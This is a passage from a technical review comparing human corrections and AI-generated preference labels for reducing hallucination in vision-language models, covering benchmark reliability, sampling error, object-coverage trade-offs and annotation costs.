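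Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the hallucination rates reached with DPO alone. It also reduced the amount of data needed. With both steps and 2,400 examples, the smaller model had a hallucination rate of 18.7% on Object HalBench, compared with 23.0% with DPO alone and 4,800 examples.

Fine-tuning on these texts helped a good deal by itself, unlike fine-tuning on GPT-4V's own descriptions, probably because these texts stay close to what LLaVA-1.5 can recognize and describe.

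Fine-tuning is useful by itself, so the comparison doesn't prove that familiarity makes DPO work better. The two steps might help independently. If each step removed a fixed proportion of hallucinations regardless of the other, the 7-billion-parameter model would have rates of 11.6% on Object HalBench and 15.1% on AMBER. Its actual rates were 13.0% and 11.6%. For the larger model, the predicted rates are 20.1% and 18.5%, and the actual rates were 16.3% and 12.8%. The combination did better than predicted in three of the four cases, which gives some support to the idea that familiarity helps. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a control model for just as long on text unrelated to the corrections.

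Yang and colleagues also checked whether DPO teaches a model to write the corrected text. On 200 heavily revised responses, DPO alone barely changed the average probability of the corrected words, as their theory predicts. Yet it cut the smaller model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by more than half, so the model evidently learned a lot by moving away from its own mistakes.

In the same tests, RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter model had hallucination rates of 16.0% on Object HalBench and 16.2% on AMBER after training on 16,000 samples. OPA-DPO had lower rates on both after training on 4,800, but it covered fewer objects (47.9% against 50.4%) and hallucinated more on MMHal-Bench (45% against 38%). When Nam and Jeong retested the two models on Object HalBench, both scored 8.6%. OPA-DPO therefore roughly matches RLAIF-V with less than a third as many examples. Comparing sample counts somewhat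 overstates its data efficiency, because each example supplies two preferred texts and the reference answers were already the preferred responses in the RLAIF-V dataset.

### Pairs that the model writes itself

The simplest way to get text familiar to the model is to let it write both responses, and recent work increasingly does this. Yu, Xu and colleagues sample several answers to each question and train a classifier to judge whether each contains a hallucination. They use the answer least likely to contain one as the preferred response and the answer most likely to as the rejected one. The model then answers again after each round of training. This method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by a relative 50.8%.

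*HII-DPO* (2026) also has the target model write both responses and selects pairs that begin identically and diverge at a particular sentence. These pairs look much like segment corrections, but no editor has to write anything.

Nam and Jeong directly tested how much it matters which model writes the descriptions. In ViPSy, LLaVA-1.5-7B normally writes the descriptions that the judge model chooses between, but here other models wrote them. The scores are averages of the same five hallucination measures as before, and lower is better.

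| Who wrote the descriptions | Average hallucination score of LLaVA-1.5-7B after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

All three outside writers are much stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B, but their descriptions made worse training data. Changing the judge mattered far less. Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini agreed with the usual judge on 98.4% and 95.8% of choices, and training on their choices gave similar results. This contrast is the best evidence that the source of the responses can matter more than the source of the labels, at least among competent AI judges. Unfamiliar wording may be only part of the reason. A strong model's worst description might also contain few errors, leaving LLaVA-1.5 little to learn from the pair.

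Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, show that the rejected text needs realistic mistakes. Their model describes an image, then, without seeing it, replaces about a fifth of the sentences with invented ones about objects that often appear alongside the real ones in its own descriptions. Training on pairs of original and altered descriptions reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate from 51.0% to 38.1%. The rate fell only to 44.4% when the invented objects were random, and to 49.6% when the model replaced single words rather than whole sentences.

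One of their results seems to contradict the on-policy argument. When they used existing reference descriptions as the preferred text instead of the model's own, the rate was again 38.1%. But the reference descriptions came from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, so the model had probably already learned to write like them.

If every answer sampled from the model contains the same mistake, no pair of those answers can correct it, and Yu, Xu and colleagues drop such prompts from training. A human or a stronger model can still supply the right answer, so outside corrections are most useful for errors the model makes consistently.

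### Evidence that corrections do transfer

None of this makes another model's data useless. The human corrections still nearly halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on Object HalBench.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues also applied their data and method to the original LLaVA. LLaVA's number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% in relative terms and its hallucination rate by 5.9%. The same corrections, which were written for Muffin's mistakes, lowered Muffin's hallucination rate on MHumanEval by 14.7%, not counting the effect of VQAv2 tuning. If the LLaVA figure comes from the same benchmark, LLaVA's rate fell less than half as much as Muffin's.

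*RLHF-V* reports a better result for OmniLMM-12B, a stronger model built with the RLHF-V method. Its mention-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 4.5%. *RLAIF-V* gives 10.9% for OmniLMM before its own preference training, which suggests a large improvement. The two papers may have tested models that differed in other ways, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

AI-labelled pairs also transfer between models. *RLAIF-V* took the pairs from OmniLMM's first round of training, in which OmniLMM had both written and judged the responses, and used them to train four other models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2. Hallucination fell in all four, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. This may be partly because OmniLMM had less room to improve, since its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench started at 19.4%, far below LLaVA-1.5-7B's. OmniLMM's grades also correlated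 with LLaVA 1.5's at 0.81, so the two may make similar mistakes, although this figure is based on the same eight question types. The experiment didn't compare OmniLMM's pairs with pairs from each model's own responses, so it can't show how much the models lost by training on OmniLMM's.

Researchers still reuse old datasets. *CHiP* used the RLHF-V corrections to train LLaVA-1.6, and *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) used a sample of RLAIF-V pairs as part of the training data for three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reusing a dataset makes training methods easier to compare because every method gets the same data, but the results probably understate how much fresh pairs would help the newer models.

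### Renewing the data for a new model

A set of human corrections should therefore be partly reusable, keeping more of its value for a new model that makes similar mistakes in similar words than for one that no longer makes them. To get the full benefit again, a team would have to collect the new model's responses and pay annotators to correct them. With AI feedback, it can rerun the same pipeline on the new responses, which takes computing time but little human work. Lu and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using pairs that each model generated itself. The response-level hallucination rate fell from 38.1% to 28.8% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 44.4% to 23.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

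Some human annotations stay useful longer than others. A correction applies to one response, but a list of what is in an image, or a correct answer to a question about it, remains true when the model changes. Yu, Xu and colleagues give their classifier such answers when it judges new responses. A team that expects to train several models might get more lasting value from paying people to write reference answers than to edit one model's output.

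Old corrections might also become more useful if the new model is first fine-tuned on them, as in OPA-DPO. Yang and colleagues tested this only with corrections of the same model's responses, so it is not yet known whether it would help with corrections written for another model.

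## How reliable the reported hallucination reductions are

Estimates of how much each label helps rely on reported reductions in hallucination rates. Several of these reductions are too small to be reliable given the number of test questions, and others occur partly because the models mention fewer things in the image.

### Sampling error

MHumanEval uses human judges and covers every type of hallucination, but it has only 146 items. A rate *p* measured on *n* items has a standard error of

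$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The standard error for RLHF-V's 55.5% is √(0.555 × 0.445 / 146) = 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 64%. Because both rates are uncertain in a comparison of two models, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 5.7 points. A gap must therefore exceed roughly 11 points to pass the usual 95% test.

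| MHumanEval comparison (all types unless noted) | Rates | Gap | 95% margin | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before and after the full RLHF-V training | 74.7%, 55.5% | 19.2 | 10.7 | Yes |
| Same, objects only | 33.6%, 21.9% | 11.7 | 10.2 | Barely |
| Same, corrections alone (after VQAv2 tuning) | 65.1%, 55.5% | 9.6 | 11.2 | No |
| LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V | 72.6%, 55.5% | 17.1 | 10.8 | Yes |
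| Qwen-VL-Chat before and after VLFeedback | 61.0%, 54.1% | 6.9 | 11.3 | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after RLAIF-V | 67.1%, 44.5% | 22.6 | 11.1 | Yes |
| OmniLMM before and after RLAIF-V | 52.7%, 35.6% | 17.1 | 11.2 | Yes |
| RLHF-V and RLAIF-V 7B | 55.5%, 44.5% | 11.0 | 11.4 | Just short |
| GPT-4V and RLAIF-V 12B | 45.9%, 35.6% | 10.3 | 11.2 | No |

The estimate of 6.9 points per thousand corrected responses is based on the corrections' own contribution, which is not distinguishable from zero. With the margin of error included, the estimate ranges from about −1 to 15. The same calculation for RLAIF-V on LLaVA-1.5-7B gives 0.7 to 2.1 points per thousand instructions. The 34.8% reduction in the *RLHF-V* abstract is distinguishable from zero, but its interval runs from about 4% to 55%.

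Ties are just as uncertain. The model trained on 200 corrections roughly matched the one trained on 2,200 rankings, but on 146 items this could easily happen even if either model were really several points better.

These margins are probably too wide, because they assume that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Both models answer the same questions, and a cluttered photograph is likely to cause errors in both. The true margin depends on how many items only one of the two models gets wrong. The corrections reduced Muffin's responses with a hallucination from 95 to 81. That gain is very unlikely to be chance if they fixed 14 responses and spoiled none (that is, added no hallucinations to responses that had been free of them), but it is within noise if they fixed 42 and spoiled 28. The gain exceeds noise only if the corrections spoiled no more than about 18 responses, and the published totals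 don't show how many they spoiled. The gap between RLHF-V and the smaller RLAIF-V model would probably pass this kind of test.

That gap may also reflect a difference between annotators. *RLAIF-V* lists exactly the same MHumanEval rates for RLHF-V, LLaVA-RLHF, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V as the *RLHF-V* paper does, so Yu and colleagues apparently reused the old judgments and had people judge only the newer models. If the second group of annotators was a little more lenient, the AI-trained models would look better than they are.

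Object HalBench has 300 images, and the gaps between models are larger. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AI labels lead human corrections by 18.4 points, three times the margin of error of 6.1 points. Differences in how teams run the test are a bigger problem than sampling error. Three teams' results for the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model range from 8.6% to 16.0%, which sampling error can't easily explain, especially if the teams used the same images. Comparisons are safest when one team has tested both models.

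### Lower rates from naming fewer objects

A model's hallucination rate can also fall without its image recognition improving. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tested how sensitive AMBER is to the wording of the prompt. When asked to "Describe the image," one version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average and had a mention-level hallucination rate of 15.1%. When asked to "Provide a description of the image," it wrote 10 words on average and the rate was 3.7%, a 75% reduction without further training.

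LRV, an early model that Yu and colleagues tested in *RLHF-V*, may be a milder case. Its developers limited the length of its responses to reduce hallucination. LRV had a fairly low response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench, 32.3%, but the highest rate of any model on MHumanEval, 82.9%. It scored 47.3 for detailed description on LLaVA Bench, compared with 79.7 for Muffin.

The most direct study of this problem in preference-trained models is *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, November 2026), which tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO photographs. The versions were RLAIF-V, HA-DPO, CHAIR-DPO (which takes its preference labels from the hallucination metric itself) and CSR (which scores its own responses with help from an image-text matching model). None was trained on human corrections.

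| Model | Mention-level rate | Object coverage | Words | Object types named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 |

All four trained models cover fewer objects than the untrained model. To estimate how much this affects their hallucination rates, Lee made the untrained model end its responses earlier by adding a constant to the score it assigns, at each step, to the token that ends the response. Lee raised the constant until the untrained model's coverage matched that of each trained model, then compared the two models' hallucination rates.

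RLAIF-V's raw gain was 11.0 points, but its gain at equal coverage was 4.3 points, so stopping early reproduced 61% of the raw gain (1 − 4.3/11.0). The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a useful estimate of this share.

Controlling for length would have missed most of this. When Lee matched word count instead of coverage, stopping early reproduced at most 24% of any model's gain. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's but name one fewer type of object on average, so the length filter on its training pairs evidently didn't protect coverage. A likely reason is that the method counts only rejected factual claims, so naming a handbag risks a penalty but describing the pleasant atmosphere doesn't.

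When models trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR were made to write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost object coverage, because nearly all the extra mentions repeated object types the caption had already named.

Much of RLAIF-V's improvement appears to be real. On the second set of photographs, when a trained model left out an object type that the untrained model had named, that object was in the image only about 40% of the time. Many users would accept losing some correct mentions to remove more false ones. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage fell by just 1.8 points, and stopping early reproduced only 20% of its gain. RLAIF-V also seems to use the image better. When Lee had it score the untrained model's captions, it lowered the probability of false object words far more than that of true ones, and most of this difference disappeared when Lee swapped in the wrong image. The other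 three models did not show this effect. However, the study covers only one base model and one prompt, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found a similar trade-off in six methods that change how a model generates text without training it. On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and coverage rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.73 on COCO images and 0.70 on AMBER. Six methods is a small sample for a correlation, and two of them reduced hallucination on COCO images without losing coverage.

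Nobody has run Lee's test on a model trained with human corrections, but there are signs of the same problem. In the equal-sized comparison by Amirloo and colleagues, human corrections lowered object coverage by about three points, while GPT-4V's ratings barely changed it. RLHF-V's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench is close to GPT-4V's, but GPT-4V mentions 2.1 times as many objects. GPT-4V's errors are also more concentrated. On MHumanEval, 45.6% of its hallucinating responses contain three quarters of its hallucinations, compared with 64.6% for RLHF-V. A response-level rate favors a model whose errors are concentrated, because ten errors in one response count the same as one.

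A model can also appear to hallucinate less on yes/no questions by answering "no" more often. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, RLAIF-V's share of "yes" answers fell from 40.6% to 33.5% on the easiest questions, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee reproduced that accuracy to within a point by pushing the model without RLAIF-V training toward "no". Alqahtani and colleagues saw a weaker form of this effect after training on Xiao and colleagues' pairs. Precision on POPE rose slightly, recall fell, and F1 went from 84.2 to about 83.9. AMBER's F1 score is calculated on questions whose true answer is "no", so part of RLAIF-V's gain there could come from answering "no" more often.

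### What the automatic measures miss

Object HalBench counts only COCO's 80 object categories, so describing a lamp that isn't in the image doesn't affect a model's score. This helps explain why reductions look so much larger on Object HalBench than on MHumanEval. Object HalBench misses much of what both human corrections and AI feedback try to correct, so this limitation doesn't clearly favor either method.

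The reference data have gaps too. Yan and colleagues checked samples from several benchmarks by hand and found that 26% of AMBER's description items had annotation errors or lacked a key object. If the annotations leave out a real object, a model that mentions it is marked as hallucinating, and this will happen more often to models that describe more. AMBER's yes/no questions had fewer bad items, but the results depended heavily on wording. When Yan and colleagues rephrased the questions so that the right answers were reversed, the models' new scores correlated at only 0.36 with their old ones. *RLAIF-V* uses only the yes/no part, so its AMBER figures deserve little weight in the comparison with human corrections.

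Yu and colleagues found MMHal-Bench's notes on each image too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so in *RLHF-V* they used human judges to measure the hallucination rate on that benchmark. Sun and colleagues had reported that the benchmark aligned well with human evaluation. Yan and colleagues later measured a correlation of 0.75 between its scores and human judgments, and 0.88 between two runs of the same test.

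*RLAIF-V* went back to using GPT-4 as the judge on this benchmark, so the two kinds of judge can be compared. Human judges gave RLHF-V and Qwen-VL-Chat the same hallucination rate, 52.1%, while GPT-4 put RLHF-V at 51.0% and Qwen-VL-Chat at 38.5%. With 96 questions, GPT-4's 12.5-point gap is within sampling error, but it shows how much the choice of judge can matter.

### RefoMB

RefoMB, the benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4V's, gives the judge much more information about each image, in descriptions that average 706 words. GPT-4V wrote six descriptions of every image, GPT-4 merged them, and people corrected and extended the result in at least three rounds. The benchmark has 120 images with three instructions each, which range from describing people to reading text and predicting what happens next. A win rate of 50% means the tested model is level with GPT-4V.

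The team checked the judge by asking a person whether 100 of its decisions on each benchmark were right. The person agreed with 96 on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Both figures may be somewhat high, because it is easier to agree with a verdict you have been shown than to reach the same one independently.

In RefoMB, GPT-4V drafted the descriptions and wrote the responses that every model has to beat. If GPT-4V misread an image and the annotators missed the mistake, its response would look correct and a more accurate one would look wrong. The prompt also promises GPT-4 a $100,000 tip for each additional hallucination it finds, which seems likely to encourage false alarms.

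The benchmark is also small for the differences it has to measure. The self-labeled OmniLMM won 58.1% of comparisons for trustworthiness on the 99 development instructions and 54.8% on the 261 test instructions. The standard errors are about 5 and 3 points, so neither result alone rules out a tie with GPT-4V. Object HalBench better supports the paper's claim of "super GPT-4V trustworthiness", with hallucination rates of 4.5% for OmniLMM and 13.6% for GPT-4V. On the development instructions, RLHF-V won 41.4% of comparisons and RLAIF-V 7B won 47.2%, a difference too small to show whether human or AI feedback works better.

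### Shared blind spots

If the labeler model and the judge misread images in the same way, training can teach a model mistakes that the judge will accept. *Preference Leakage* (2025) documents a related bias in text-only models: judges favor models trained on data from the judge itself, a model derived from it, or another model in its family. This risk is clearest for VLFeedback, because GPT-4V labeled the data and GPT-4 judges MMHal-Bench.

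Human corrections beat VLFeedback on MMHal-Bench in both tests with equal numbers of examples. Any judge bias toward VLFeedback's GPT-4V labels would have reduced that lead, so the true advantage of the corrections could be larger. Such bias is a greater concern for the pairs in which GPT-4 inserted the mistakes, because they nearly tied with human corrections when scored by judges from the same model family.

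RLAIF-V's large lead over human corrections on Object HalBench is less open to doubt, because the benchmark uses human labels to establish which objects are in the image. The main doubt is coverage, which Yu and colleagues didn't report for either model.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would train copies of the same model separately on human and AI labels, then compare the results at equal object coverage. RLAIF-V's long captions show that matching length isn't enough. People should check at least a sample of the responses for all types of error, without knowing which model wrote them. Any model used as a judge should come from a different family than the labeler.

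The test set also has to be much larger than MHumanEval. When hallucination rates are near 50%, detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five takes about 400 responses per model, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,600. Testing both models on the same items and publishing the result for each item would reduce the number of responses needed.

Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds. Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Lee gives confidence intervals, but they come from resampling the images, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. Until someone repeats the training, a gap of a few points between models trained on human labels and models trained on AI labels could be due to the choice of seed.

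The coverage check, at least, would take very little extra computing. If a model always picks its most likely next word, a single run of the untrained model is enough to work out where it would have stopped at every setting. A team repeating the shared-prompt test on LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore find out how much of the 18-point lead remains at equal coverage.

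## What a human correction and an AI label cost

In 2023, a human comparison of two responses cost about $0.30. A segment correction probably cost closer to $1, and AI labels cost roughly one to four cents per image. The gap in published prices is wider, mostly because the best-known AI price seems to be about ten times too low.

### Human comparisons and corrections

Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or $0.30 each. At $10 an hour, that buys 1.8 minutes of a crowdworker's time. That is enough to read two short replies but not to check every detail of two long ones, which may be one reason the workers' labels were so inconsistent.

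The $10 wage is the average that Yu and colleagues paid the annotators of RefoMB's image descriptions. The annotators needed English equivalent to a TOEFL score of at least 110.

The RLHF-V corrections have no published price, and Li and colleagues put "N/A" in that row of their cost table. The price has to be estimated from the annotators' wage and the time they spent. For each response, an annotator had to read about 64 words, compare them with the image, and rewrite between two and three segments. Five minutes per response is a reasonable guess, but three or eight are also plausible.

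| Assumption | Per response | 1,400 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes at $5 an hour | $0.25 | $350 |
| 5 minutes at $10 an hour | $0.83 | $1,167 |
| 8 minutes at $20 an hour | $2.67 | $3,733 |

Under the middle assumption, a corrected response costs almost three times as much as a comparison, but each corrected segment costs $0.31, about the same as a comparison. The original 1,400 corrected responses would have cost less than half as much as Sun and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons, and the 5,700 in the later release would have cost about $4,750.

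### The annotation work behind MM-RLHF

*MM-RLHF* (2025) gives the best information on how long careful annotation takes. More than 50 annotators and eight experts worked for two months on about 30,000 questions to produce the dataset's 120,000 pairs. For image questions, they scored responses from four strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They also explained their reasons and ranked the responses. The annotators wrote a correct answer if all the responses were equally bad, or made a worse version by adding mistakes if all were equally good. The experts checked samples of the work and sent poor annotations back.

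Questions in the "long" group, where GPT-4o's answer exceeded 128 characters, took over eight minutes each on average, which costs at least $1.33 at $10 an hour. Ranking four responses gives up to six pairs, so each pair costs about $0.22, close to the price of a crowdworker's comparison.

The cost of the whole project is harder to estimate. If all 30,000 questions took eight minutes each, the annotation would take 4,000 hours and cost $40,000, or $0.33 per pair. But 50 people working full time for eight weeks would work 16,000 hours and cost $160,000 at the same wage, or $1.33 per pair, not counting the experts' pay. Some annotators may have worked part time, and training and repeated annotation could account for much of the remaining difference.

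The team argues that this work is worth paying for because models are poor at comparing similar responses. On 170 pairs from the dataset, GPT-4o chose the same response as the human annotators 74% of the time, but it matched them on every pair for only half of the questions. On short answers, it agreed with them on 56% of pairs, barely better than chance.

This is weaker evidence against AI labels for hallucination than it seems. On long answers, the type most similar to image descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95% of pairs. The test also treats the human ranking as correct, so it can't show that the experts were right when GPT-4o disagreed with them. Each category has about 34 pairs, so the percentages for single categories are rough.

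The examples in the paper's appendix are better evidence for human judgment. In one, a geometry question asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to calculate it. The labeler model's top-ranked response tried to answer anyway, while the human annotators recognized that the question couldn't be answered.

Part of the annotators' time also went into a reusable labeler, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique of a response before scoring it. It agreed with the human rankings 75% of the time without critiques, 79% when it learned from the annotators' written reasons, and 85% when GPT-4o first expanded those reasons. The gain from 75% to 79% is only about seven pairs. The final model agreed with the annotators more often than GPT-4o did, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same annotators. A model like this can label new responses at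 little extra cost, which spreads the original expense over many more labels.

The dataset did little to reduce hallucination. Training on it lowered the response-level hallucination rate of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision from 44.0% to 41.7% on an object hallucination test. The model's rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%, although its average grade rose from 3.22 to 4.08. Unsafe behavior fell much more, from 40.2% to 13.9% on the team's own measure. The annotators were paid to judge much more than hallucination, and only about a third of the questions belonged to the long image group. Dividing the project's whole cost by its effect on hallucination would therefore overstate the cost of using human labels to reduce hallucination.

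### VLFeedback's published price

Li and colleagues estimate that each GPT-4V rating costs $0.0003. Each instruction has four responses with three ratings each, so its twelve ratings cost $0.0036, which they round to $0.004. At the rounded price, rating all 82,400 instructions would cost about $330.

Their comparisons with human labels are inconsistent. The same table lists LLaVA-RLHF at $0.50 per sample, although Sun and colleagues reported $0.30. The text puts GPT-4V's cost at about 1/45 of the human cost.

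| Human price | AI price | Human price ÷ AI price |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30, from Sun and colleagues | $0.004 | 75 |
| $0.50, from Li and colleagues' table | $0.004 | 125 |
| $0.18, the price implied by the 1/45 ratio | $0.004 | 45 |

GPT-4V's list price suggests that the $0.004 figure is the one in error. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in November 2023, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, $0.004 would buy 400 input tokens or 133 output tokens, but not both, which is too few for an image, rating guidelines, four responses and twelve ratings with reasons.

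A more realistic request might have 1,500 input tokens, about half of them for the image, and 600 output tokens, or 50 for each rating and its reason. It would cost

$$1{,}500 \times \frac{\$10}{10^6} + 600 \times \frac{\$30}{10^6} = \$0.015 + \$0.018 = \$0.033$$

This is about eight times the published price. A misplaced decimal point would explain both the difference and the ratio. If an instruction really cost $0.04, each of its six pairs cost $0.0067, which is exactly 1/45 of $0.30. This is only a guess, and a large discount from OpenAI could also have made the labels cheaper.

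At $0.033 per instruction, the ratings for VLFeedback would have cost about $2,700, nearly as much as LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons, but they yielded 399,400 usable pairs against 10,000. Six pairs made from the same four responses carry less information than six separate comparisons, though, so the price per pair makes AI labels look somewhat cheaper than they are.

### Labels from open models

Open models have no fee per token, but they need computing time. Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs to collect the data for their 7-billion-parameter model. That is 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 instructions, or 86 seconds on one GPU per instruction. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, the data cost $576, or $0.036 per instruction. Rental prices vary a lot, and at $1 to $3 an hour each instruction would cost $0.024 to $0.072.

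Labels from free models were therefore probably no cheaper than GPT-4V's ratings. But the RLAIF-V figure, unlike the GPT-4V one, includes sampling the responses, and checking each claim separately takes time. The 12-billion-parameter model that labeled its own responses needed almost the same time, 50 hours, so using a smaller labeler didn't save time here.

Wu and colleagues give the most detailed cost breakdown, which covers the altered images and instructions they use in training. Finding the objects in an image costs $0.002 per entry, and handling the instruction adds $0.002 and $0.003. These fees come to $0.007, and editing the image takes 8.3 seconds on an A100. At $1.50 an hour, the GPU time adds about a third of a cent, which brings the total to $0.010.

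They estimate that manual annotation would cost about $0.30 per entry, "over 40×" as much. Including GPU time, which they leave out, lowers the ratio to about 29. They give no source for the $0.30. It matches the price of having a crowdworker choose between two replies, but altering a photograph and rewriting a question takes much longer. A person would probably charge far more for that work, so the true ratio could well be higher than 40.

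| Dataset or method | What one unit is | Published figure | Estimated cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | One comparison | $3,000 for 10,000 | $0.30 |
| RLHF-V | One corrected response | None | $0.83 ($0.25 to $2.67) |
| MM-RLHF, long questions | Four scored and ranked responses | Over 8 minutes | At least $1.33 |
| VLFeedback | Twelve ratings of four responses | $0.004 | $0.033 |
| RLAIF-V | One instruction, with up to two pairs | 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 | $0.036 ($0.024 to $0.072) |
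| Wu and colleagues | One altered image and instruction | $0.007 and 8.3 GPU-seconds | $0.010 |

### What the price per label leaves out

The published price of VLFeedback's ratings excludes the cost of generating the responses. GPT-4V probably answered about a third of the instructions, or roughly 27,500. If each answer used 800 input tokens and 150 output tokens, these answers cost about $340 at list price, slightly more than the published price of all the ratings. The open models wrote another 300,000 responses, which took GPU time.

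Human labels need responses too, but RLHF-V needed only 1,400. The larger costs of human labels are preparation and supervision. The MM-RLHF team wrote five-level rating scales for three criteria and built a web interface with a section for reviewers. M-HalDetect's annotators also had to pass a training course. Such expenses are about the same for a thousand labels as for ten thousand, so they add the most to the cost per label in small datasets.

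AI labels also have fixed costs, because somebody has to develop the prompts and check the results. Yu and colleagues used eight A100s for 1.7 hours to prepare the small language model that splits responses into claims. Li and colleagues had six volunteers compare responses to see how often people agreed with GPT-4V. If each volunteer judged all 400 pairs, the check would have cost $720 at $0.30 per judgment, more than twice the published price of GPT-4V's ratings for the whole dataset.

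If preparing and checking a set of labels cost $1,000 for either kind, a human correction in a set of 1,400 would cost $1.55 in total and a GPT-4V label $0.75. The human correction would then be only about twice as expensive. In a set of 82,400, the two would cost about $0.85 and $0.045, making the human correction about 19 times as expensive.

Skipping the human check is risky even when a labeler seems accurate. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, Zhu and Gligorić (2026) had models label the sentiment of characters in short clips from the television series *Friends*, and tested whether main characters were more often negative than supporting ones. The human labels showed that they were, but the most accurate model setup, which used only the transcript, led to the opposite conclusion. That setup was only 61% accurate, so this is an extreme case. But Zhu and Gligorić also cite work on images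 in which labels with 90% accuracy still gave unreliable statistical estimates until researchers corrected them with a few hundred human labels. Preference training isn't statistical estimation, but it has a similar weakness, since a labeler that always misreads clocks will teach the same mistake many times. Checking for such patterns with 400 human comparisons would cost $120 at $0.30 each.

Some labels are unusable. VLFeedback lost about a fifth of its pairs because both responses had the same score. In Wu and colleagues' image edits, over 90% passed an automatic test of whether the new object was recognizable, so up to a tenth may have been unusable. In *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the number of attempts varies from image to image. A model hides parts of a correct description, then fills them in while looking at a similar but different photograph, which should introduce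 believable mistakes. If the new text is too close to the original, the method tries the next photograph, and after a fixed number of failures it abandons the image. The team pays for every attempt, including those that never produce a pair.

API limits slow AI labeling. If a provider allows 1,000 requests a day, labeling 82,400 instructions at one request each takes about 82 days, longer than the whole MM-RLHF annotation project. Li and colleagues saved time and money by requesting all twelve ratings at once, but this may have let the helpfulness ratings influence the faithfulness ratings.

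Larger datasets are also more expensive to train on. Li and colleagues trained each model for up to 20 hours on 16 A100s, which would cost up to $480 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which took six hours on eight A100s, would cost $72. The final training stage for RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight GPUs and would cost under $12.

Testing adds to the total cost with either kind of label. Xing and colleagues left benchmarks that need GPT-4 as a judge out of some of their experiments, partly because of their budget. In *RLAIF-V*, the human annotators recorded only whether each response contained a hallucination, to limit the cost. Cheap labels make it easy to train many versions of a model, but they don't reduce the cost of each human evaluation.

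### An AI label at newer prices

Token prices have fallen since GPT-4V's launch. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With the same token counts as before, the twelve ratings for one VLFeedback instruction would cost $0.0079, less than a quarter of the 2023 price.

The earlier experiments found that checking single claims works better than rating whole responses, but it uses many more tokens. For example, a labeler checking four responses with ten claims each would receive the image and a short question 40 times, at 800 tokens per request, and give a five-token answer each time.

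| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Twelve ratings in one request | Forty claims, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $30 (GPT-4V at launch, 2023) | $0.033 | $0.326 |
| $1.25 / $10 (GPT-5.1 at launch, 2025) | $0.0079 | $0.042 |
| $0.125 / $1 (a model at a tenth of that price) | $0.0008 | $0.0042 |

In 2023, checking claims one at a time with GPT-4V would have cost slightly more than a human comparison. At the 2025 price it costs about a seventh as much. The same calculation gives the cost for a model on sale in late 2026, with that model's prices applied to 1,500 input and 600 output tokens for the ratings, or 32,000 input and 200 output tokens for the claims. Discounts for sending the same image repeatedly would lower the cost of checking claims.

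Newer models can also use more tokens because many reason before they answer, and providers charge for the reasoning as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning would add $0.01 at GPT-5.1's price and more than double the cost of the ratings. Smaller inputs can offset some of the added cost. Zhu and Gligorić combined 16 frames of a video into one image and got labels nearly as good as those from the full video, at about 15% of the token cost. That worked for identifying a video's topic, but shrinking a photograph would be riskier when the labeler has to count cups or read a clock.

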